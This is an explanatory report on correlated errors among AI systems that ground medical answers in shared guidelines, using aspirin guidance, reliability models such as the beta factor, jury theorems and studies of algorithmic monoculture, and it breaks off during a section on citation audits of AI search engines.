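# Correlated failure when AI systems ground answers in a few trusted syntheses

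## Trusted syntheses and how AI systems use them

A trusted synthesis is a document that sums up many studies and that readers treat as authoritative. Doctors who want to know whether a treatment works usually consult a clinical guideline, a systematic review or a public agency's advice page rather than the original experiments. Outside medicine, Wikipedia articles and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, play much the same role. AI systems now also answer questions from such documents, and at least one widely used medical product uses only them.

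In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for and appraise all the studies on a question. Many reviews contain a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care written by a panel, usually based on systematic reviews. Several groups of people have made choices about a recommendation by the time it reaches a doctor.

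### From trial to guideline

Deciding whether a person with no history of heart disease should take low-dose aspirin every day means weighing a lower risk of a first heart attack or stroke against a higher risk of bleeding in the gut or brain. Both effects occur because aspirin hinders clotting.

The evidence starts with trials such as ASPREE (Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly). Its investigators enrolled 19,114 people in Australia and the United States, aged 70 or over (65 or over for US minorities), and randomly assigned them to 100 milligrams of aspirin a day or a placebo. After a median of 4.7 years, aspirin had brought no significant benefit and more bleeding, according to *Late-life, visit-to-visit blood pressure variability*, a later analysis of the same participants. These results already reflected the investigators' judgement. They chose survival free of dementia and serious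 physical disability as the main outcome. They also enrolled mostly people who reported no regular aspirin use beforehand (89%), so the trial mainly tested whether older people should start taking it. *Short- and long-term impact of aspirin cessation in older adults* points out that this left open whether those already taking it should stop.

A trial's results also depend on who is allowed to take part. Holder, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease*, applied the entry rules of 14 aspirin trials to the health records of 570,211 people in England. The median trial would have excluded 90.7% of them, and 24% would not have qualified for any of the trials. They conclude that many of the trials may overestimate aspirin's net benefit because investigators often excluded people at high risk of bleeding.

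The review team makes the next choices. Its members define the population, treatment, comparison and outcomes, write a search strategy, and decide which studies qualify. When Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) reran this process in *GUIDE* for 12 questions from British eye-care guidelines, the searches returned 25,744 records, and only 135 remained at the end.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues advice on preventive care, commissioned a review for *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), which updated its 2016 advice. The reviewers found 13 randomised trials of aspirin's benefits, with 161,680 participants, and pooled results in a meta-analysis. The simplest meta-analysis is a weighted average. If trial *i* gives an estimate *yᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ*, the pooled estimate is Σ(*yᵢ*/*sᵢ*²) ÷ Σ(1/*sᵢ*²), so large, precise trials count for more than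 small ones. The reviewers used a variant suited to rare events. Across 11 trials of low-dose aspirin, the odds ratio for nonfatal heart attack was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96), so the odds were about 12% lower with aspirin. The odds ratio was 1.58 for major gastrointestinal bleeding and 1.31 for bleeding inside the skull, and deaths did not change significantly.

Whether a person benefits on balance depends on both the odds ratios and how common heart attacks and bleeds are without the drug. Suppose, for illustration, that among 1,000 untreated people, 50 would have a nonfatal heart attack and 10 a major gastrointestinal bleed. The pooled ratios then imply about six fewer heart attacks and about six more bleeds with the drug. Deciding whether that is a net benefit requires a judgment about how bad a heart attack is compared with a bleed.

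To help with that, the task force commissioned a microsimulation, a computer model that follows imaginary patients through life and adds up the years they gain or lose. Among other things, the modellers assumed that aspirin has no effect on cardiovascular deaths and, in their base case, none on colorectal cancer, although the 2016 advice had taken a benefit against that cancer into account. They found a modest net benefit for people aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%, roughly none for people who start in their sixties, and a loss for those who start in their seventies.

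The panel then gave aspirin a grade of C for the 40-to-59 group, which means the benefit is small and the decision should be an individual one. It gave a D for people aged 60 or older, which is advice against starting aspirin. In 2016, the same body had recommended aspirin to people aged 50 to 59 at that level of risk if they had no raised risk of bleeding, could expect to live ten more years and were willing to take it for that long.

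Other panels, looking at largely the same trials, reached different conclusions. According to a comparison by Holder and colleagues, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells doctors not to offer aspirin routinely for this purpose, while the European Society of Cardiology allows it for people with diabetes at high cardiovascular risk. For a 55-year-old without diabetes, with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 12% and no special risk of bleeding, an AI system that relies on the 2016 American advice will suggest starting aspirin. A system that relies on the 2022 version will leave the decision to doctor and patient, and one that relies on the NICE guideline will advise against routine use. Each of these answers for the same patient would cite a respectable source.

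### Strength of recommendation and level of evidence

Panels rate their trust in the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendations. Many use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations for cascade screening and secondary prevention*, a guideline for relatives of people with disease of the thoracic aorta, describes the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Raters then subtract one or two levels for serious problems: a risk of bias, conflicting results, studies of the wrong population or outcome, too little data, or signs that unfavourable studies were not published. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect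 is very large or grows with the dose.

Recommendations have two main strengths, strong and weak (also called conditional). A strong recommendation implies that most patients would want the option and that clinicians would rarely depart from it. A weak one implies that the right choice varies with what patients value. A panel has to consider more than the certainty of the evidence when it decides on a recommendation's strength. The panel for *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on children's allergies, also weighed patients' preferences, cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility, and settled the wording by discussion.

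The strength of a recommendation can therefore differ from the certainty of its evidence. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a Brazilian guideline for anaesthetists, allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence when a measure is cheap, clearly useful and nearly without risk, and a weak one on good evidence when doubts persist. Aspirin is an example of the second case. According to *Current Antithrombotic Treatments for Cardiovascular Diseases*, European and American cardiologists both give it a weak recommendation for selected patients (Class IIb) with the highest rating for evidence (Level of Evidence A). Large trials have measured its benefit and harm well, and the two nearly cancel out. Many other recommendations rest on far weaker evidence. If an AI answer mentions a guideline's advice but omits either rating, the reader can't tell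 these situations apart.

Software has begun to do some of the panels' work. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, AI agents search, screen, extract data, propose certainty ratings and draft recommendations, and human experts step in at set points. The certainty ratings matched those of the original guidelines 86% of the time. Without the experts and the cross-checks between agents, agreement fell to 69%. Two agents extracted each figure independently, and the software called in an expert if they differed. The errors this check missed, about 2% of the extracted data, were all missing numbers, which set off no alert because the software flagged only mismatches.

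### How a synthesis gets into an AI answer

A language model can get a synthesis from its training data, the open web, or a collection that people have compiled for it.

In training, developers adjust a model's parameters until it predicts large amounts of text well. That text can include guidelines and the far more numerous articles, leaflets and forum posts that repeat them. The model can then generate the usual advice on aspirin without a search. But it has no dependable record of where the advice came from, and an editor cannot delete one outdated recommendation from it like a page from a website. Text from before and after the 2022 change has shaped the same parameters.

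With open web retrieval, the system searches the web when the user asks a question. It can find guidance published after training ended, but it can also find a 2016 news story or a supplement seller's blog. Which of these the model reads depends largely on the search engine's ranking. Curation limits retrieval to sources that people have chosen and checked. They choose the sources before anyone asks a question and can, at least in principle, explain and revise their choices.

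Developers use both kinds of retrieval for grounding, which means making a model base its answer on supplied or retrieved documents, usually with citations. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds passages and the model writes its answer from them. Designs differ, but a typical system works as follows.

1. The operator splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
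2. A user asks a question, and the embedding model turns that into a vector as well.
3. The search program compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *d*, commonly by cosine similarity, (*q*·*d*)/(‖*q*‖‖*d*‖), which comes closer to 1 the more the two point the same way. Many systems add a keyword search, and a further model that re-sorts the best candidates.
4. The software pastes the top few passages into the model's input, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.
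5. The model writes the answer. Some systems then check each statement against the passage it cites.

Every step can go wrong. Cosine similarity reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true or current, so the 2016 and 2022 statements on aspirin may score almost alike unless the operator has removed or labelled the older one. The model can also misread a passage or rely on its training instead. Better engineering can reduce all of these faults, but it does much less about a passage that is itself wrong. If the search finds the right guideline and the model reports it faithfully, the answer will repeat any errors in the guideline, and a doctor who follows the citation will find that the source matches the answer.

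### Products that answer from curated medical content

OpenEvidence has the widest documented use of any AI assistant among American clinicians. Its developer, also called OpenEvidence, says the assistant is free to doctors and supported by advertising. The company relies on training as well as retrieval. According to the trade publication Knowledgespeak, it trains its models on peer-reviewed literature in preference to the open internet, and answers come with sources that physicians can check.

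Much of that literature is licensed. OpenEvidence (2025) announced an agreement covering everything the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published in its journals since 1990. The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, followed with an agreement covering trials, guidelines and clinical reviews, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) announced an agreement with another large publisher in August. OpenEvidence also has arrangements with organisations that produce syntheses. Its answers include the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, with links to the network's site, and it has similar arrangements with the American specialist societies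 for obstetrics and urology and with the Global Initiative for Asthma. A licence from the publisher Wiley covers the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them. Guideline panels around the world also use those reviews, as Cochrane notes, so a single review can enter an answer twice, directly and through a guideline.

In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which applies the GRADE framework to medical literature in real time, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). Guideline panels use reviewers and deliberation for the same task.

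The best figures on use come from a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 and summarised in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The researchers followed 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent OpenEvidence 270 million queries in two and a half years. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly on treatment and management, and clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary for Swiss doctors, says that such questions make up between 35% and 88% of the total, depending on the specialty, and that doctors are least able to check the answers to them. It also notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content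 to the company. Use may well grow further, because in December 2026 the company offered to integrate OpenEvidence into every US hospital's electronic patient records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

UpToDate Expert AI works from a much narrower base. UpToDate is a reference work that medical experts write and review, and hospitals have subscribed to it for decades. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* puts its readership at more than three million clinicians and explains that the AI version draws its answers only from UpToDate's text, with no access to the wider web. Wolters Kluwer (2025), the publisher, promised at launch that one click would show an answer's assumptions, its source in UpToDate and the reasoning behind it. By August 2026, about 2,500 American hospitals and health systems had adopted the AI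 version, more than 90% of UpToDate's institutional customers in the country, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026). That figure counts institutions, so it cannot be compared with OpenEvidence's count of individual users. HLTH (2026) reports a partnership that combines OpenAI's technology with Wolters Kluwer's curated content.

Newer entrants are licensing the same sources. Abridge (2026), whose software works with conversations between doctors and patients, has licensed the journals of the NEJM Group and the JAMA Network. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports disagreement over whether specialist products of this kind answer better than general-purpose models.

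Doctors depended on shared guidelines long before AI systems existed, because few had time to appraise, for example, 13 trials of aspirin themselves. AI systems add speed and scale to that dependence. When a panel revises its advice, an operator can replace one document and change the answer that every later user gets. A mistake in the document spreads just as efficiently, and the answers that repeat it include a citation. The open questions are whether relying on a few syntheses concentrates error and, if it does, whether having answers that people can trace and correct justifies that risk.

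## What correlated failure is and how to calculate it

When several AI systems answer from the same guideline and the guideline contains an error, they tend to get the same questions wrong. How serious this is depends on three things that people often confuse. The first is each system's error rate, which is the share of questions it answers wrongly. The second is the correlation of errors between systems, which measures how much their mistakes fall on the same questions. The third is the harm done to people when every system is wrong at once, which depends on how they use the answers.

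*Correlated failure* means that several systems are wrong on the same questions more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. A system's error rate and the correlation between its errors and those of other systems can change separately. A developer who connects a careless assistant to a good guideline will probably lower its error rate, but if competitors use that guideline too, the same step will raise the correlation between its errors and theirs. Patients may or may not end up better off. A *single point of failure* is a component whose error alone makes everything that depends on it fail, such as a guideline that every system follows without checking.

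### Five systems and one shared source

Suppose five AI systems answer the same yes-or-no medical questions and each is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong on a question is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A majority is wrong when three, four or five systems are. Adding up those cases gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

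or about 0.12%.

Now suppose half of each system's errors come from one shared source. The source is wrong on 2.5% of questions, and all five systems repeat its errors. Each system also makes its own mistakes on other questions, so its total error rate is still 5%.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors from a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each system | 5% | 5% |
| Expected wrong answers per question, out of five | 0.25 | 0.25 |
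| At least one system wrong | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| Majority wrong | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| All five wrong | 0.00003% | 2.5% |

In both cases, the five systems give about 250,000 wrong answers in total across a million questions. If their errors were independent, all five would probably never be wrong on the same question. With the shared source, half of the wrong answers fall on the same 25,000 questions, which all five systems get wrong.

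### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use this calculation to decide how much they can trust backup equipment. Two pumps protect a plant better than one, but the second adds much less protection if the same flood or maintenance error can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen write in their teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 and that it is perhaps the most widely used approach across industries.

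The derivation is short. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, published in 1989, splits a component's total failure probability *Q* into two parts. *Q*₁ is the probability that the component fails alone, and *Qₘ* is the probability that a shared cause makes all *m* components fail. Beta is the shared fraction:

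β = *Qₘ* / (*Q*₁ + *Qₘ*), so that *Q*₁ = (1 − β)*Q* and *Qₘ* = β*Q*.

All *m* components fail together either because the shared cause strikes or because each happens to fail by itself. For small *Q*, the probability is therefore about

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]ᵐ.

With *Q* = 0.05, β = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the shared term is 0.025 and the other term is about one in a hundred million. The calculation for the majority has to account for the systems' own errors occurring only on the 97.5% of questions where the source is right. Their rate on those questions must be 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or 2.56%, to keep each system's total at 5%. At least three of the five systems make such errors together on about 0.016% of questions. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.52% of questions, almost always because of the source.

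The shared term, β*Q*, does not contain *m*, so adding five more systems that use the same source would not change the 2.5%. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about safety sensors, where the common-cause term is the same whether a plant needs one working sensor out of two or two out of three.

The 50% beta assumed in the example is high by hardware standards. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives betas of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of safety systems and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Even at a beta of 5%, all five AI systems would be wrong together on 0.25% of questions, which is 8,000 times the rate for independent errors.

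Engineers also divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the property that exposes several components to the root cause. If a panel misreads a trial, the misreading is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that many AI systems retrieve the panel's guideline. Better panels would reduce root causes, and a wider choice of sources would reduce the coupling. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach from hardware to software in the digital control systems of industrial plants.

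The model assumes that every component fails whenever the shared cause occurs. That assumption is less realistic for AI systems than for pumps in a flooded room, because an AI system may miss the faulty passage, or its training may lead it to a different answer. A related approach, the binomial failure rate model, gives each component some probability of surviving the shared cause. Suppose each system repeats the source's error 80% of the time, and the source still accounts for half of each system's errors. The source must then be wrong on about 3.1% of questions. Imperfect copying makes it rarer for all five systems to be wrong together, which now happens on only about 1% of questions. It does little to protect a majority vote, which is wrong on about 3% of questions, slightly more than before.

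### The effective number of independent opinions

Correlation also limits how much anyone gains from consulting more systems. Give each system a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each is right with probability *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the average correlation between pairs of scores is *r*, the variance of the average becomes

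*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*,

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. The effective number of independent opinions is the number of independent systems whose average would vary just as much:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that when *r* is positive, the effective number of judges on an AI panel cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many take part. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

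In the example with the shared source, the correlation between any two systems' errors is about 0.49. The five systems therefore amount to 1.7 independent opinions, and adding more such systems would never raise that above about two. Real models can be similarly redundant. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another in meaning, and compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine models were worth about two independent votes.

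The formula concerns the variance of an average, so the effective number shows how little an average gains from adding more systems. It can mislead when used to estimate how often all the systems are wrong at once. If 1.7 independent systems were each wrong 5% of the time, the chance of them all being wrong would be 0.05 to the power of 1.7, or 0.6%. In the example, the actual chance is 2.5%, four times as high. Calculating it requires modelling joint failures directly, as the beta-factor model does.

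### What a shared source does to majority votes

The usual argument for asking many people, or many AI systems, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

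The result depends mostly on votes being independent, which is easy to assume by mistake. Voters who never speak to each other can still read the same newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence, make votes correlate even when no voter influences another.

The theorem can still hold when errors are correlated. *Odds Law* states the exact condition: as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which the average voter is more likely wrong than right. Two large groups with the same individual error rate and the same correlation can therefore have very different majority error rates. Suppose the systems in one group are never wrong on the easy half of all questions and are wrong 10% of the time, independently, on the hard half. Each has an error rate of 5%, and their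 errors have a correlation of about 0.05 because they cluster on the hard questions. The majority in a large enough group will still almost always be right. Suppose the systems in another group also have a 5% error rate, but their correlation of 0.05 comes from a shared source that is wrong on 0.28% of questions. Adding more systems cannot bring that group's majority error rate below 0.28%.

Other forms of dependence also keep a majority vote's error rate from falling to zero as more models are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother statistical model, in which a shared factor with a bell-curve distribution makes all the AI models somewhat more or less prone to error on a given question. If each AI model is wrong 5% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half of the underlying variation, the formula implies that the majority's error rate falls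 only to about 1%, however many models vote.

The closest match to AI systems that consult one guideline is the model in Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors judge from a shared body of evidence, not from seeing the crime, and that evidence may be misleading. For example, the wind may have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene. If ten jurors have wrongly acquitted a guilty defendant, the eleventh will probably do so too, because the ten errors suggest that the evidence is misleading. In the model, the jurors' votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed.

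Dietrich and List assume that jurors share the same evidence and that each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority verdict approaches the ideal interpretation, and its chance of being correct approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. This limit is lower than in earlier models with opinion leaders and dominant schools of thought, where the majority still converged on the truth, only more slowly, unless votes were too highly correlated.

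If AI systems replace the jurors and a guideline replaces the courtroom evidence, the ideal interpretation is a perfectly faithful report of the guideline. Adding systems, or making them more faithful, brings the majority's answers closer to the guideline's. If the guideline is wrong on 2.5% of questions, the majority's reliability can approach but not exceed 97.5%.

Unanimity doesn't help either. Suppose a claim, such as that an old drug works for a new use, starts with a 10% chance of being true, and the shared source errs 2.5% of the time whether such claims are true or false. By Dietrich and List's formula, even an unlimited number of systems relying on that source and all affirming the claim would raise its probability only to 81%. Five systems with independent errors and the same 5% error rate as before would raise it above 99.99%. A reader who sees five assistants agree can't tell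 from that which case applies.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related situation, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. By analogy, sharing an accurate algorithm would serve decision-makers well in normal times but badly after a shock.

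*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can leave firms worse off even without a shock. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, their lists are identical, and the second firm to hire has to take its second choice. If they rank candidates separately and put different people first, the second firm still gets its first choice.

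Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must be better on average than that ranking's runner-up. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better people to choose from.

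The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between adopting it too and keeping its own human evaluators. Such a level exists because the firm would prefer its own evaluators if the algorithm were only as accurate as they are, since independence has value, but would adopt the algorithm if it were nearly perfect. At the level in between, a firm that keeps its evaluators does exactly as well as one that joins its rival on the algorithm. It would do better still if the rival also went back to human evaluators, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is just slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it whatever the other does, and both are still worse off than if neither used it.

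This result doesn't carry over directly to medical advice. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but two doctors can give two patients the same correct answer without leaving either patient worse off. In the five-system example, the shared source leaves the average quality of answers unchanged. The incentive does carry over, because each developer gains by choosing the most reliable guideline available and bears little of the harm when the systems as a group lose their independence.

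*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), a later paper that Raghavan co-wrote, is more sceptical of the case against monoculture. It rejects the best-known objection, that a shared hiring algorithm will shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, although they may be different people. Hedden and Raghavan find it a stronger objection that a monoculture wastes information, because algorithms with different errors can correct each other. That objection holds if the single algorithm is about as good as each of its rivals. A shared algorithm that combined all of them could match or beat the diverse arrangement, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build it in practice. (The later discussion of curation covers whether one better source beats several worse ones.) *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic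 Monoculture* (2026), which puts a limit on how much a hiring market can lose through shared advice, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

### How alike models' errors already are

Models make similar mistakes even without a shared curated source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of matching résumés to jobs. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and where most questions have ten options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, against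 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar errors on both leaderboards. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so switching suppliers may not provide the hoped-for diversity. Shared errors also made it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

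The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a correlation coefficient and cannot be used in the formula for effective opinions. The chance baseline also makes the finding look stronger than it is, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, when exam writers usually include one that looks right.

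Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards with a baseline that allows some questions to be harder than others and some wrong options to be harder to rule out. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they also found that this method can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the method treated every question that all of them missed as simply hard. The correlation reappeared as they added more varied models. They conclude that the Helm data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

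When two assistants agree on a wrong answer, a doctor who relies on their agreement is misled just as badly whether the question was hard or the assistants' training was too similar. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because a new source will not help much with a question that is hard for everyone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) measured the practical loss. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Weaker models, as well as correlated errors, can lower a vote's accuracy below that of its best member. But 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

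Forecasts give a more direct estimate of correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations of their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent opinions. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5.

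The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome, 0 or 1, is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently choose numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96 because they share the outcome. The figure of 1.2 still correctly describes how little averaging these forecasts helps, but it is weak evidence that the models share a particular bias. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found none, although the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

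Results on total failure are milder. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) examined 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but people rarely received an unfavourable decision from every model with no way to get a better one. Rewording the prompt was enough to produce some variety, even from one model. An earlier study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech had more worrying results. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), rival products from 2020 to 2022 all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than expected from their separate error rates.

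These findings are compatible. In the five-system example, all five systems are wrong on one question in 40. Many people would call that rare, but it is about 80,000 times the rate for independent errors. Gorecki and Hardt's models also did not answer from a common document. Their result will be too optimistic for systems grounded in a shared guideline if that guideline overrides the variety that comes from different training and prompts.

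### When correlation does harm

Correlation is not bad in itself. Systems that rely on a correct guideline are right together, and nobody is worse off because their answers match. In the worked example, all five systems are right on 86% of questions when they share a source, but on only 77% when their errors are independent. If every wrong answer harms one patient and the harms add up, the expected total harm is the same in both cases. A patient who asks one system and acts on the answer faces a 5% risk of error whether or not the systems' errors are correlated.

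One exception is harm that grows faster than the number of errors. A hospital can treat a few patients a week who bleed after bad advice, but it may struggle if every patient in the region gets the same advice at once.

The more common exception is when one system's answer is used to check another's. Suppose a doctor asks one assistant about a dose and a pharmacist asks another. If the doctor's assistant is wrong and the pharmacist's is right, the disagreement prompts someone to look further. When the doctor's assistant is wrong, the pharmacist's is right 95% of the time with independent errors, but only 49% of the time with the shared source. If all five systems are asked and they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 4 in 10 million with independent errors and 2.8% with the shared source. A single system is wrong 5% of the time, so with the shared source, agreement among all five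 cuts the risk by less than half.

Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, describes the same danger in groups of AI agents that check each other's work. Agreement among several agents looks to a human supervisor like evidence that the process has worked, but shared weaknesses easily produce agreement too. The supervisor therefore has the least reason to intervene when all the agents have failed.

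The harm from a shared error depends on whether anyone would have compared the assistants' answers, and on what else could reveal the error. A laboratory result or a patient's reaction can expose an error that every assistant makes. Such signals are much weaker for preventive treatment. If a guideline wrongly recommends daily aspirin to a healthy 65-year-old, a later bleed looks like bad luck, and a disagreement between two assistants might have been the doctor's only warning.

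## Whether AI systems share sources and defer to them

A faulty source misleads two assistants at once only if both use it and both repeat its error. But one assistant's search may return different pages, or its model may stick with a correct answer it learned in training. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on questions outside medicine. AI search engines cite surprisingly different pages, although those pages may well repeat the same guideline. Most models, however, readily give up a correct answer when given a note that attributes a wrong one to a trusted source.

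### How to measure shared sources

Auditors send the same questions to several AI search engines, record the pages the engines cite and usually count the citations by web domain, such as cdc.gov. They summarise the counts with three measures.

The *Gini index*, best known as a measure of income inequality, describes how unevenly an engine spreads its citations. If it cites *n* domains, domain *i* receives *xᵢ* citations and the average is *x̄*, then

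*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ÷ (2*n*²*x̄*).

The Gini index is 0 if every domain receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if one domain among many receives nearly all of them. An engine that makes 100 citations to ten domains, 55 to Wikipedia and five to each of the others, has a Gini index of 0.45.

The *effective number of domains* is the number of equally cited domains that would give the same concentration of citations. If *pᵢ* is domain *i*'s share of the citations, it equals 1 ÷ Σ*pᵢ*². In the example, that is 1 ÷ (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²), or about 3.1, so citations to the ten domains are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among three. This measure is unrelated to the effective number of independent opinions, despite the similar name.

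These two measures can give different results. If the engine also cites 90 more domains once each, Wikipedia's share falls from 55% to 29%, and the effective number of domains rises from 3.1 to 10.8. The Gini index stays at 0.45 because it now includes 90 domains with hardly any citations. A high Gini index can therefore come from a long tail of rarely cited sites as well as from a few dominant ones.

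The *Jaccard overlap* between two engines is the number of sources that both cite, divided by the number that at least one cites. Two top-ten lists with eight domains in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The measure penalises lists of unequal length. If one engine cites five pages and another cites the same five plus 15 more, their overlap is only 0.25.

Correlated failure depends more on how much the engines' sources overlap than on how concentrated each engine's sources are. Two engines could each have a Gini index of 0.9 and share no domains.

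### Four audits with different answers

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary interfaces, and collected 2,848 answers. The Gini index of the cited domains was 0.68 across all four engines, and ranged from 0.49 (Copilot) to 0.65 (ChatGPT) for single engines.

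Much of the 0.68 index comes from a long tail of rarely cited domains rather than from a few sites that supply most of the answers. The engines cited 59% of the domains only once, and the 25 most popular domains together received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia came first with 3.6%, followed by PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, with 3.3%. The site of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change received 0.8%, and that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 0.4%.

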